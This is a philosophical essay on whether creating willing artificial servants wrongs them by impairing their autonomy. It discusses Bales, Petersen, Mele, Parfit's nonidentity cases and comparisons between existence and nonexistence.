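# Whether Impaired Autonomy Is a Reason Against Creating a Being

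## The objection and the case that prompted it

Autonomy is appropriate self-governance, as opposed to having one's actions and desires imposed from outside. The familiar reasons based on autonomy are reasons not to coerce or deceive existing people or run their lives for them. It is less clear what reasons autonomy gives someone who is deciding whether to create a being that would have little of it. Parents can face this question, and engineers may one day face it too. The ethics of procreation is relevant because philosophers in that field have long discussed acts that give someone a defective life but are also the only way that individual could have existed. The theory of autonomy is also relevant because it has to explain what it means for someone's self-governance to be impaired.

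The creation objection holds that impaired autonomy gives no strong reason against creating a being, whatever it implies about how to treat the being afterwards. Its defender can grant that the being matters morally and that its autonomy is badly impaired, but still argue that no one loses by its creation, since no one would have been freer if the being had never existed.

### Bales's willing servant

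The objection developed in a debate about artificial servants. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Adam Bales (2024) asks whether it would be wrong to build AI systems that matter morally and want only to serve us. The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford released it as a working paper in October 2024, and PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, lists it as forthcoming in *Philosophical Quarterly*.

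Bales defines a servant as a system that people create to satisfy their desires or follow their orders, and that does so. Its servitude is willing if it desires to serve and has no contrary desire, unlike that of someone who serves for a wage or from fear of punishment. Bales adds six stipulations, most of which remove some other ground for complaint. The servants are roughly as cognitively sophisticated as humans. Serving makes them happy. Their work never requires them to do anything morally impermissible. They could leave at any point but never will, because they have no desire that leaving would satisfy. They are "mere" servants, with no desires unrelated to their service. They want to serve from the first moment they exist, so no earlier desires had to be overwritten to make them willing.

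The case removes much of what people dislike about servitude, since nobody needs to own these beings or force them to work, and they do not suffer. Bales argues that something is still wrong, because creating them impairs their autonomy. In his view, it does so both because all their desires derive from someone else's and because their makers designed them for that purpose. He concludes that we have reasons, which he considers strong, not to create them.

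A being has moral status if it matters morally, to some extent, for its own sake. Humans and many other animals have moral status, but rocks do not. Philosophers disagree about what confers it. Many point to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, while *Artificial Persons* (2026) emphasizes personhood instead. Bales assumes without argument that some future artificial systems will have moral status, and the creation objection does not challenge that assumption. The objection does not depend on what the being is made of or on which account of moral status is correct.

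Writers use "autonomy" loosely, to mean self-control, authenticity or freedom from coercion, and Bales treats these as dimensions of one thing. He focuses mostly on the dimension of psychological independence. He does not claim that a desire compromises autonomy merely because it has an outside cause, since every human desire would then do so. He also does not think it is enough that someone chose the desire on purpose, because he doubts that his own autonomy would be impaired if a god had designed him. He suspects that a designer can leave a being's autonomy intact by choosing its goals with its flourishing in mind and giving it substantial freedom to decide, on reflection, how to pursue them, but the willing servant's designer does neither.

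A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. A promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to go, and a medical emergency can outweigh it. Bales adds that reasons not to impair autonomy are requiring reasons, which we ought to act on unless something outweighs them. The pleasure of a walk is a reason to go out, but not a requiring one, because a person who stays at home for no particular reason has done nothing wrong. So when Bales says there are pro tanto reasons against creating willing servants, he means that we ought not to create them unless other reasons outweigh those against.

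He also limits his question to the ethics of creating artificial servants, and expressly sets aside how we ought to treat them if they already exist. Someone could think that we owe an existing servant a great deal, such as protection or help in acquiring other interests, and still be undecided about whether creating it was wrong. The creation objection depends on keeping these two questions separate.

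### Petersen's defence and the line between creation and alteration

Steve Petersen, the main defender of willing servitude, defends building and employing non-human persons who want, by design, to do tasks that humans find unpleasant (*The ethics of robot servitude*, 2007). He distinguishes this from slavery, which he says is wrong for any person, whatever that person is made of. Slavery requires forcing someone to work against their will, he argues, and a robot that wants to do the laundry would not be working against its will.

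Petersen's 2011 book chapter *Designing People to Serve* illustrates the view with an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, which produces a person to almost any specification at the push of a button. Some buttons produce people with ordinary human inclinations, others people who love mathematics or sculpture, and others people who take great joy in clean laundry. Petersen finds no principled reason against pressing the laundry button if pressing the sculpture button is acceptable. He denies that the laundry-lover is less autonomous, because all of us start out with desires we did not choose. The laundry-lover could also, in principle, reflect on its desires and give them up, as some humans give up food or sex.

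Petersen restricts his thesis to design from scratch, in which a person comes into being with the desires already in place. He contrasts this with what he calls post-identity modification, which means altering an existing person's desires into servile ones that they would earlier have rejected. He takes such alteration to be uncontroversially wrong, and he suspects that much of the unease about designed servants comes from confusing them with victims of brainwashing.

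Some familiar examples involve both alteration and creation. Bales opens with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which the rulers breed the Delta caste for menial work and then give them electric shocks as babies to make them hate flowers. The shocks are alteration, because they act on a child who already exists, while the breeding is closer to creation from scratch. A reader who recoils from the whole arrangement may be reacting to the shocks, so the Deltas are poor evidence about creation alone. Bales says that the example does not isolate a single moral consideration.

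The line may not divide real cases cleanly. Developers shape the dispositions of current AI systems by training them, and if a being with moral status emerged partway through, further training would change the desires of an existing being. Bales mentions this possibility and sets it aside. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) observes that developers cannot create such systems without training them, so training is not straightforwardly the alteration of an existing moral patient (a being with moral status). *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an artificial system, Emma, whose makers could not create her so that she wholeheartedly endorsed her servitude from the outset. Even if the creation objection justifies creating a willing servant, it does not justify making Emma endorse her servitude later. The objection is clearest, and most worth testing,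 in the case Bales and Petersen both use, a being that never had any other desires.

*Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025) condemns designing delightedly servile persons, on the ground that self-respecting persons should be ready to reject other people's values. This is an objection to creating them at all, so treating them better afterwards would not answer it.

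### The objection stated

Neither Bales nor Petersen sets out the creation objection in full. Petersen has little need to, because he denies that a designed servant's autonomy is impaired. He comes near it when he considers whether autonomy might come in degrees, with a life devoted to laundry having less of it. In the 2007 paper he equates this worry with the complaint that such a life is unfulfilling, and answers that refraining from making the laundry-lover does not give that person a better life. In the 2011 chapter he asks "who exactly is wronged" when someone presses the laundry button. He replies that it cannot be the laundry-lover, because it did not exist before its desires did.

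An objector who accepts Bales's claim about impairment can take over Petersen's reply and apply it to autonomy directly. What follows is a reconstruction, and not a quotation from either of them:

1. Reasons of autonomy concern how we treat someone.
2. Before a being is created, there is no one to treat.
3. Declining to create the being gives no one more autonomy.
4. So autonomy gives no strong reason to decline.

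Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because acts can affect people who come into existence later. A man has a strong reason not to bury a mine that will maim a child not yet conceived, so the mere absence of a victim at the time of acting does little to show that there is no reason against the act. Premise 3 states how the servant's case differs. If the man had not buried the mine, the same child would have grown up uninjured, but if the makers refrain, the servant will never exist to be free.

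This exposes a gap in the support Bales offers. He spends most of his paper on whether the servant's autonomy is impaired, and less on how strong the resulting reasons are. To show that they are strong, he appeals to a wife who defers to her husband in everything, to human slaves and to victims of hypnosis. Each of these people has impaired autonomy but could have existed with more. The judgement that they are gravely wronged may be correct without applying to a being that could not have existed with more autonomy.

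The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone. The argument also has to assume that a strong reason of autonomy must concern either the treatment of someone who already exists or the prospect of more autonomy for somebody. An opponent can accept the premises and reject that assumption.

Bales considers two arguments that impaired autonomy gives no strong reasons against creation in particular. The first appeals to other acts of creation. If impaired autonomy weighed heavily against creating willing servants, it should weigh heavily elsewhere too, and we might then have to condemn acts that seem innocent, such as breeding labradors to fetch or having a child in a repressive society. This argument shows at most that the reasons are not strong, without explaining why. The second, which is closely related to the numbered argument, does offer an explanation. It holds that creation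 does not leave the servant worse off, because the alternative is nonexistence, and that an act is impermissible only if it leaves someone worse off. The two arguments are independent, so someone who rejects the comparison between breeding labradors and making a servant has not thereby answered the argument from nonexistence.

They also support different conclusions. The strongest is that impaired autonomy gives no reason at all against creation, so a maker could ignore it when deciding. A more cautious objector might accept that it gives a weak reason, enough to break a tie but not to outweigh an appreciable benefit. Both are versions of the creation objection, since both deny that the reason is strong. A separate claim is that the reason, however strong, never makes creation impermissible. The argument from nonexistence leads to this claim, and Bales is right that it would not formally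 contradict his own conclusion, because he argued only for pro tanto reasons. But he concedes that reasons that could never make creation wrong would not, in a sense, count for much.

Different evidence would refute each of these claims. A single case in which the prospect of impaired autonomy properly tipped an even choice would refute the boldest version. To refute the cautious version, that prospect would have to outweigh something substantial. The claim about permissibility would be false if even one act of creation were wrong because of what it did to autonomy. Such a case would not by itself show that the reason was strong, since even a weak requiring reason can make an act wrong when there is no reason to do it.

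Someone who wants to resist the creation objection, or to live with it, has several options:

- Find another baseline, that is, another state with which to compare the servant's actual condition. The comparison might be with the life of an independent being of similar abilities, and not with nonexistence.
- Allow that an act can wrong someone without costing them anything on balance.
- Judge the servant's life by a standard that any created life ought to meet, whatever the alternatives for that individual were.
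- Look to the creator's attitude, and ask whether making a being for such a purpose is disrespectful or manipulative even if the being loses nothing by it.
- Accept the objection and rely on duties that begin once the being exists. Petersen already recognises some of these. If the laundry-lover ever reasoned its way out of its passion, he says, forcing it to continue would be slavery; and if the laundry ran out, we would owe it some unnecessarily dirty clothes.

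## Whether an act of creation can impair autonomy

Someone who raises the creation objection accepts that the willing servant's autonomy is impaired but disputes what follows from this. They may not need to accept the impairment. If nobody can impair a being's autonomy merely by creating it, Bales's argument fails at an earlier step, and the objector need not mention nonexistence. Whether creation alone can impair autonomy depends on what "impair" means and on what makes a desire someone's own.

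### What "impair" could mean

Bales stays fairly neutral about what counts as impaired autonomy. He allows that a person's autonomy might be impaired because they have less of it than they would in some salient alternative, because they lack it entirely, or because someone has breached a duty connected with autonomy, which could be a duty to oneself.

An individual can have less autonomy only in comparison with something. When a captor wears down a prisoner's will, we compare the prisoner with her earlier self. When parents never let a child decide anything, the child has no freer past, but she could have grown up differently. The willing servant has no freer past either, because it wanted to serve from its first moment. Nor could it have been created differently, since a non-servile system built in its place would presumably, as Bales grants, have been a different system. So if the comparison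 must be with another state of the same individual, creating the servant cannot lessen its autonomy. The phrase "salient alternative" allows other baselines, such as the lives of independent beings with similar abilities, but anyone who uses one has to defend it.

We can say that a being lacks autonomy without comparing its condition to another condition it was or could have been in. Similarly, a child born deaf has impaired hearing even though nobody damaged it, and even if she could not have been born with better hearing. But a stone also lacks autonomy, and nobody would call its autonomy impaired. To call the servant's autonomy impaired, we have to add that the servant is the sort of being that should have some, presumably because its mind is about as sophisticated as ours.

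A breach of duty does not require an earlier or alternative self either, since a maker could fail in a duty by how it shapes someone, whatever else might have happened to that individual. An objector who grants that creating the servant breaches even a prima facie duty, meaning one that binds unless something outweighs it, has granted that there is a reason against creating it. The objector can still call that reason weak, but can no longer hold the strongest version of the creation objection, on which impaired autonomy is no reason against creating a being.

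### What went wrong with Beth

History-sensitive theories hold that a person's autonomy depends partly on how they came to have their desires. Philosophers support these theories with cases of people who are alike now but have different pasts. In a story by Alfred Mele, which Bales retells, Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is less industrious but thrives in her own way. The dean cannot bear Beth's laxness, so he hypnotises her and makes her psychologically like Ann in the respects that matter. Intuitively, Ann is autonomous and Beth's autonomy is now severely impaired. Since the two women are now alike in those respects, the difference seems to lie in their histories.

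The dean, however, altered an existing person, and he did several things at once. He erased values that Beth had lived by, bypassed her capacity to control her own mental life, and treated her mind as his to rearrange. He may also have left her with values she cannot get rid of. Any of these might explain the verdict that he impaired her autonomy. Someone who creates a willing servant erases no values and bypasses no capacity, because the servant's capacities and desires begin together. Creation could still involve giving the servant values it cannot get rid of, or treating its mind as the maker's to arrange. Someone can therefore agree that the dean impaired Beth's autonomy and still deny that a maker impairs the servant's.

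In his later *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) defends a condition under which a person is not responsible for doing something. For years the person's values, for which he was himself responsible, ruled out even wanting to do it. Manipulators then suddenly reversed those values without his consent, so that now he either cannot bring himself to refrain or could refrain only because of values they supplied. This is a negative historical requirement, because a responsible person must lack such a past. A being that has always wanted to serve had no earlier, opposed values to reverse, so the condition does not excuse it.

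A positive requirement would make some sort of past necessary, so no agent would be responsible for its first act. Mele hesitates to accept one because of imaginary agents such as Athena, who comes into existence by magic with her beliefs, desires and values in place. He is not sure that Athena is possible, but he thinks that if she is, she may hold her values autonomously from the start, provided she can shed them. John Martin Fischer favours a positive requirement in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021).

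A positive requirement would not help Bales much. Any newly made adult would fail it, including one whose maker gave it wide interests and wished it well. The servant might also meet it quite soon. An earlier version by Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which Mele discusses, requires agents to come to see themselves, on the basis of evidence, as making things happen and as fair targets of praise and blame. A servant could probably do that within a few weeks of starting work.

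Mele's example closest to a fresh start involves Mike, a small boy who is only just becoming responsible for anything. Manipulators replace Mike's rascally values overnight with kind ones, and the next morning he is kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold him responsible for the kindness, partly because the new values contrast with the ones the manipulators erased. Michael McKenna objects that children's starting values are a matter of luck anyway, so it cannot matter how they got them. Even if Mele is right about Mike, his explanation relies on the erasure of earlier values, and the servant had none to erase.

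All of this concerns moral responsibility, which is different from autonomy. In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) discusses another of Mele's cases, in which manipulators turn a different Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. He argues that it would be reasonable to blame her if she then maliciously injured someone, because her act would express real ill will, whatever its origin. He may be right, but because his argument rests on what other people can reasonably resent, it doesn't settle whether she governs herself.

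Ahistorical theories would make the objector's case easier. Harry Frankfurt, whom Mele quotes as an opponent, holds that if someone acts on a desire wholeheartedly, and it fits with the rest of his psychology, then as far as responsibility goes "it really does not matter how he got that way". The willing servant is about as wholehearted as a being could be, so if autonomy works the way Frankfurt thinks responsibility does, the servant's autonomy is intact.

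Even Frankfurt, though, thinks that one kind of wholehearted agent lacks freedom of the will. Talbert describes Frankfurt's example of a willing addict, who approves of his addiction but would take the drug whether he approved or not. Frankfurt thinks the addict may still be responsible for taking it. If the servant would go on serving no matter what it came to think of serving, it lacks freedom of the will for the same reason, whatever its history.

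### Desires the agent cannot shed

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* says that philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy but disagree about why. The hypnotised Beth resembles someone who has been brainwashed. On Mele's account of creation, which Bales reconstructs from brief remarks in Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, the servant seems more like an addict.

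On this account, an outside influence is illegitimate when it compels someone to adopt a desire rather than merely causing them to. To compel an existing person, a manipulator must bypass her capacities for control. A maker compels a new being by implanting desires that it is "practically unable to shed" because they are so deep that it lacks the psychological resources to weaken them much. This test can apply to a being with no earlier self because it depends on what the being can do about its desires once it exists.

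Humans may fail the test for some desires, since we are plausibly born with desires for food and warmth that we cannot shed. Bales answers that these are a small part of a rich mental life, in which we can shed many other desires and develop new ones by legitimate means. The servant has no desires apart from its service and none that would prompt it to change, so Bales considers it a clear case of compulsion.

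Petersen would dispute this, since he thinks the laundry-lover could reason its way out of its passion. But he also says that this may be roughly as unlikely as our reasoning ourselves out of eating and sex. He and Bales therefore roughly agree about what the servant will do, but disagree about whether an ability it has in principle, and will almost certainly never use, is enough for autonomy. Mele's test is practical, and Athena passes it because she has a robust ability to shed each of her attitudes. A servant with that ability would pass too, even though, like Athena, it had no past.

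The account applies to more than servitude. A maker who gave someone an unsheddable passion for mathematics and no other interests would impair that person's autonomy just as much, and Bales accepts that unsheddable desires can impair autonomy without being servile. It is also unclear how much the act of implanting contributes. A being that came about by accident with the servant's psychology would be no better able to revise its desires. If its autonomy is impaired too, then what matters is the being's condition, and the maker matters only for having brought about a being in that condition. If its autonomy is not impaired, we need to explain why having a maker makes the difference, and the inability to shed desires does not explain this, since both beings share it.

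### Derivative desires and the deferential wife

Bales's argument about content concerns a different feature of the servant, that all its desires derive from someone else's. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Bales argues that a being hardly governs itself if it always checks what someone else desires and then aims at that. He relies on a strong substantive theory of autonomy, according to which what a person wants can count against their autonomy however they came to want it.

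Bales's model is the deferential wife, whom the philosopher Thomas Hill described in 1973. She is utterly devoted to serving her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and has sex whenever he is in the mood. Hill thinks she lacks sufficient self-respect, and Bales adds the view, which several philosophers share, that autonomy requires self-respect. For Bales, a self-respecting person must both believe that she matters and respond appropriately to her own value. Someone whose reasons all concern another person's wishes does not respond in this way. He thinks the failure is worse when the devotion is one-sided, so that the servant's life revolves around a master whose attention is elsewhere.

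The servant is a purer case of servility than the wife, because even a very servile human has some wants of her own. But it may also matter that the wife has plausibly absorbed an oppressive idea of her place, and that her deference may frustrate her other desires, whereas the servant has suffered no oppression and has no other desires to frustrate. Bales replies that he would judge a father who was extremely servile towards his children in much the same way, and that having no independent desires can hardly make a being more independent. The second reply is convincing about independence. The example of the father is less convincing, because he too could have had a fuller life of his own, and some of our dismay at his servility may come from knowing that.

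Schwitzgebel and Garza, whom Bales discusses, made an earlier argument based on self-respect, but it mainly concerned servants willing to give up their existence for a trivial human wish. Bales thinks such servants would lack self-respect, but a willing servant need not be so self-sacrificing. His appeal to derivative desires is meant to cover the less self-sacrificing servants.

Bales acknowledges that the argument from content applies to beings whose goal is service, and does not cover a being that directly desires to do laundry. Petersen's favourite example, the laundry-lover, is such a being. It wants clean laundry for its own sake, consults nobody, and would still want to wash shirts if its owner stopped caring about them. Bales therefore has to rely on the manner of its creation to object to this case.

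### Influences that disrespect agency

Bales prefers an account based on how a being is created. The account is relational, meaning that a person's autonomy depends partly on how others relate to them. He suggests that an influence on someone's desires is illegitimate when it involves a lack of respect for that person's agency. He draws on Joseph Raz, who regards autonomy as partly a social ideal, violated when coercion or manipulation subjects one person's will to another's. Only agents can be disrespectful, so neither physics nor evolution threatens our autonomy by shaping us, and parents need not do so either. On his view, the servant's makers do threaten its autonomy, because they direct its agency toward their own wishes and so treat it as a tool. They also show disrespect indirectly by making a being that will lack self-respect.

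The claim that an influence impairs autonomy when it disrespects someone's agency would be circular if disrespecting agency simply meant impairing autonomy. Bales avoids this simplest form of circularity by treating the value of agency as basic and saying what the disrespect consists in. An observer could find out that a maker chose a being's desires to suit the maker without first deciding whether the being is autonomous.

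If a being without self-respect already has impaired autonomy, as the argument from content implies, then the indirect kind of disrespect identifies who is responsible for the impairment but not a further way in which the being fails to govern itself. Any independent objection must then rest on the claim that we treat the being as a tool. Petersen denies that such treatment is disrespectful. He argues that the laundry-lover pursues a permissible end of its own while doing our washing, so we do not use it as a mere means, much as readers and authors use each other without disrespect. Bales's account gives someone who agrees with Petersen no neutral reason to change their mind. Bales acknowledges this, since he aims to show that judgements about cases fit a plausible theory and does not claim that the theory supports them independently.

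On this account, the maker's disrespect explains why the servant's autonomy is impaired, so a critic of willing servitude could also make a separate argument that the disrespect is wrong in itself. That argument would not need the claim that the servant's autonomy is impaired.

### The molecular duplicate and the Kantian dilemma

In his main argument against the relevance of origins, Petersen imagines that natural selection, over hundreds of millions of years, produces humans who do not enjoy tobacco and are born with much stronger desires to do art or science. He thinks it would be odd to say that they had less autonomy than we have. He then supposes that the Person-o-Matic produces a molecular duplicate of one of them. If the evolved person is free and the duplicate is not, then freedom depends on how someone came into existence, even when the result is exactly the same, which Petersen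 finds hard to believe. He extends the argument to people who love nothing more than helping others, and then argues that a desire for clean laundry can be held as freely as an equally strong desire to sculpt.

Defenders of history-sensitive theories will say that Ann and Beth already refute the principle behind this argument, since they too are alike inside but only Ann seems autonomous. Petersen can reply that Beth's autonomy is impaired because of what the dean took from her, whereas the duplicate has lost nothing. He can also find some support in Mele's discussion of "minutelings", which closely resemble the duplicate. These are human bodies that are grown unconscious for years, given the complete psychological profile of an actual person, and then live for at most a minute. Mele does not say whether a minuteling is responsible for what it decides. If he is undecided about a copy with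 no past, his own story of Ann and Beth can hardly show that the duplicate is less free.

The argument is much weaker against claims about content. It shows at most that the evolved being and its copy are equally autonomous, and both could be unfree. If natural selection produced people with only derivative desires, the substantive theorist would say their autonomy was impaired too. Petersen's examples obscure this because sculptors and scientists have absorbing interests of their own.

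Petersen's other argument, from his 2007 paper, is a dilemma for followers of Kant about a being engineered to love laundry. If the being has the potential for autonomy, he argues, we do not wrong it by letting it pursue its ends, and would wrong it by stopping it. If it lacks that potential, giving it our laundry wrongs it no more than loading a washing machine wrongs the machine.

Petersen admits that this dilemma is simplistic as it stands. Both halves concern what we may let the being do once it exists, while Bales asks about the decision to make it that way. It also treats autonomy as something a being either has or lacks. But the deferential wife plainly has the potential for autonomy, and most people who worry about her think she exercises too little of it. Petersen sees that a Kantian could say the same about a life spent doing laundry, and he considers this the strongest Kantian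 form of the objection.

The washing machine poses a difficulty for anyone who takes impairment to be a complete lack of autonomy. If the servant has no capacity for self-governance, it is harder to say whose agency the makers disrespected. Bales needs a being with enough agency to call for respect but too little independence to govern itself. His willing servant seems to fit, since it reasons and plans about as well as we do but has no goals of its own.

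### A life planned from conception

Mele devised another case that tests both sides. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Knowing both, she assembles a zygote in a woman named Mary so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will deliberate rationally, judge it best to perform a certain act, and so bring about the event. Ernie is mentally healthy and ideally self-controlled. If he has any unsheddable values, they play no part in motivating the act.

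*Aborting the zygote argument* (Kearns 2011) sets out the zygote argument in full. The first premise is that Ernie is not free or morally responsible, because of the way his zygote came about. The second is that, as far as freedom is concerned, he does not differ significantly from anyone who grows from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe. The conclusion is that determinism rules out freedom. Kearns also reports a remark by Mele that helps the creation objector a little. Mele says that, strictly speaking, one can manipulate only what already exists, so Diana designs Ernie and does not manipulate him. Kearns sees no problem with the idea of manipulating someone in advance and thinks the choice of word makes no difference to the argument.

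Fischer takes Petersen's side in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, arguing that Diana's intentions are irrelevant. In his version, Ernie's parents conceived him because their contraception failed. Fischer then supposes instead that they wanted a baby, that they had detailed hopes for him, and finally that they conceived him so that he would perform the act thirty years later. None of these changes seems to affect whether Ernie is responsible for the act. Nor does it seem to matter whether Diana or a mindless robot implants the zygote. But Fischer concedes that someone who starts from Diana's case may be drawn to the opposite conclusion, and he calls the result a stalemate.

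Fischer's cases are awkward for Bales, who holds that a person's autonomy is impaired if they have their desires because those desires serve their creator's interests, whatever the desires are. That seems to imply that Ernie's autonomy is impaired if Diana wanted the event for her own sake but may be intact if she wanted it for his, even though his zygote, character and whole life are the same in both cases. This would be a very odd claim about responsibility. It is less odd as a claim about autonomy if autonomy is partly a matter of proper relations between people, since those can depend on what one person wants from the other. A reader who thinks of autonomy as a power to run one's own life will probably side with Fischer.

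The Ernie case does not help Petersen much either. Mele stipulates that Ernie has excellent self-control and that no unsheddable values influence his decision. Even if Ernie is free, that does not show that a being would be free if it could not shed any of its desires, or if it had no aims except other people's. The case shows at most that design need not impair autonomy, which Bales already accepts.

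Kearns suggests that Ernie seems unfree because Diana's control over him is successful and hidden. If Diana miscalculates and Ernie lives a life she never planned, or if he discovers the plan and rebels, few people would call him unfree. Kearns says the same of a version in which Ernie learns of the plan and fulfils it only out of gratitude. In this version, Ernie resembles a willing servant who knows why it exists and is glad of it, except that the servant's makers chose its gladness along with everything else, while Diana's plan did not rely on Ernie's gratitude.

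Mickelson argues instead that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself in the way that freedom requires. That would be true of everyone, so it would give no reason to object to making servants in particular.

### Whether design alone is enough

Bales thinks the purpose of a design matters. The philosophers Jürgen Habermas and Maciej Musiał object to deliberate design more generally. Habermas was criticising positive eugenics, the attempt to improve people by selecting their traits. Musiał followed him and applied the argument to artificial people in a 2017 reply to Petersen. The blog post *The Ethics of Designing People* (2019) reconstructs and criticises Musiał's argument.

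On that reconstruction, someone whose traits another person selected cannot fully be the author of their own life. Ordinary parents mostly press their expectations on a child who can already object, whereas a designer builds them in before there is anyone who could object. A short person may wish he were taller without feeling that he is living up to anyone's wishes, but a person designed to be short can trace his height to somebody's decision. Musiał adds that design places the maker above the person made, and so undermines equality between them.

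Bales answers Musiał with his example of the creator god. He thinks he would still be autonomous if such a god had designed him. The blog post contains a possible reply, that all humans would share the same status under a creator god. This may defend the argument about equality, but it does little for the argument about authorship, because nobody could have answered back to a god before birth either.

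*The Ethics of Designing People* also questions whether people who grow up naturally create their own desires in any deep sense, since evolution and upbringing shaped them too. It argues that the designer's aim matters more. Making someone to do the ironing is troubling, but a designer could instead aim to produce a person with greater powers of independent thought and no assigned end. Bales makes much the same distinction. *The Ethics of Designing People* adds that a technology able to design people could probably reprogram them later, so a designed person who disliked their purpose could escape it, though this would be of little use to a willing servant, who would never ask to be reprogrammed.

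Musiał's argument about frustration does not apply to the willing servant, because a being with no contrary desire will not resent living up to its makers' expectations. The claim about authorship still applies, but it implies that a maker who picks someone's interests for that person's own good impairs autonomy, as does one who wants free labour. Anyone who thinks the kinder maker does not impair autonomy has to give up the general claim and explain what is special about servitude.

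### Where the objector can stop

On some theories, autonomy is wholehearted agreement among one's desires, whatever their source. If so, the servant is autonomous, and the objector can agree with Petersen that there is no impairment. But the objector must also accept that the hypnotised Beth, once she is wholehearted about her new life, is as autonomous as Ann. The objector can avoid this implication by holding that history matters only when someone overrides or erases what was already there. On that view, the dean impaired Beth's autonomy, but nobody who makes a being from scratch can impair its autonomy in this way.

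That second position is easier to accept, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with servility in someone who had no earlier values. A woman whose parents raised her from infancy to defer in everything may never have had other values for them to erase. If her autonomy is still impaired, the reason must be either what she desires or her inability to revise her desires, and either reason would also apply to a being created to serve willingly.

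Bales presents his conclusion as conditional on theories of autonomy that are history-sensitive, relational and substantive, but the argument from derivative desires needs only a substantive theory. On such theories, the servant's condition impairs its autonomy, and it could never have existed in a better condition. The objector therefore has to argue, as they also must on Mele's test of unsheddable desires, that a condition gives no strong reason against creating an individual who could not have existed in a better one. If Bales's disrespect account is right, this will not be enough, because a maker can treat someone as a tool without leaving them worse off.

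## What the created being is compared with

The argument from nonexistence is the objector's fullest case that the makers may create the willing servant, however impaired its autonomy. Bales, who rejects the argument, sets it out in steps:

1. If the makers had not created the servant as it is, it would never have existed.
2. Existing as a servant does not leave it worse off, on balance, than never existing.
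3. An act is impermissible only if it leaves someone worse off, on balance, than they would otherwise be.
4. Creating the servant leaves no one else worse off.
5. So it is permissible to create the servant.

Premise 3 is the person-affecting principle. Bales thinks it is false, but that dispute is separate from what we should compare the servant with. Premise 4 is mostly a stipulation. Real servants might put human workers out of a job, but a complaint on the workers' behalf would not concern the servant's autonomy. The baseline comes from premises 1 and 2, which together state that the servant's alternative was nonexistence and that its life is no worse for it than nonexistence.

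The argument is about overall wellbeing and concludes with a claim about permissibility, whereas the creation objection is about autonomy and the strength of a reason. An objector can adapt the argument by replacing premise 3 with the claim that autonomy gives a strong reason against an act only if the act leaves someone with less autonomy than they would otherwise have had. The adapted argument still needs premise 1 and a comparison with nonexistence, but the comparison is of autonomy rather than wellbeing.

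### Parfit's cases

Derek Parfit made the underlying puzzle famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* collects his cases. In one, a fourteen-year-old girl chooses to have a child. She is too young to be a good mother, so the child has a bad start in life, though its life is worth living. Most of us think she should have waited several years. But by then she would have conceived from a different egg, and a different child would have had the better start. It is therefore hard to say that her choice was worse for the child she had, and there may be nobody else it was worse for.

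Another case involves two medical programs. One would test pregnant women for a condition that harms the child, and treat it. The other would test women before they conceive, for a condition that cannot be treated but always disappears within two months, and doctors would advise those who have it to wait. Treatment saves a particular child from being born with a disability, while waiting benefits no particular child, because a woman who waits has a different one. Parfit thought that the programs would be equally worthwhile if each led to the same number of healthy births. If he is right, it matters less than one might expect whether the healthy child and the disabled child would have been the same individual.

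In Parfit's third case, a whole community uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse afterwards. But a policy on that scale changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive would owe their existence to it. Parfit asks how many of us could claim we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. If the later people's lives are still worth living, the policy seems to be worse for none of them, yet it is surely a bad policy.

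In these non-identity cases, the individual would not have existed without the act that gives them a defective life. The servant's case is similar, but it differs in a way that matters for premise 1. The egg and sperm that the girl's child came from make it the individual it is, while its mother's age gives it a bad start. In the servant's case, a single decision about its desires supposedly both makes it the individual it is and gives it a bad start. Whether it does depends on how far an individual's desires determine its identity, which Parfit's cases don't settle.

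### Never existing as a term of comparison

Suppose for now that premise 1 is true. Premise 2 then requires us to compare the servant's life with its never having lived, and philosophers disagree about whether this comparison is possible. In *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, Pummer imagines Lucy, who never exists but would have had 80 years of good life if Jill and Jack had had sex at a particular moment. Comparativists hold that existing can be better or worse for someone than not existing. Existence noncomparativists hold that one state of affairs can be better for Lucy than another only if she exists in both.

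The standard argument for noncomparativism is that if existing is better for me than not existing, then it would have been worse for me never to have existed, which seems absurd because there would have been no me for it to be worse for. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Better to be than not to be?*, reply that comparativists can reject this inference. If existing is better for someone than not existing, then not existing is worse for her than existing. It does not follow that it would have been worse for her had she never existed, since she would not have been there to stand in that relation. On their account, existing is better for a person if it is fitting to prefer it for her sake, and someone can have that preference on behalf of a person who actually exists.

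Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, reject a related argument, that comparisons with nonexistence fail because merely possible people have no being at all. They argue that this proves too much, since it would imply that no world is better than any other for anybody. Comparativists defend different claims. Ingmar Persson holds that never existing can be worse for beings who remain merely possible. Bykvist, in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, argues that Persson's argument for this is invalid and that the premises needed to repair it are highly problematic. *Glad to be alive* (2023) defends a more modest claim, that if a person exists, her existence can be better for her than never having existed. That claim is enough here, because premise 2 concerns a servant who does exist.

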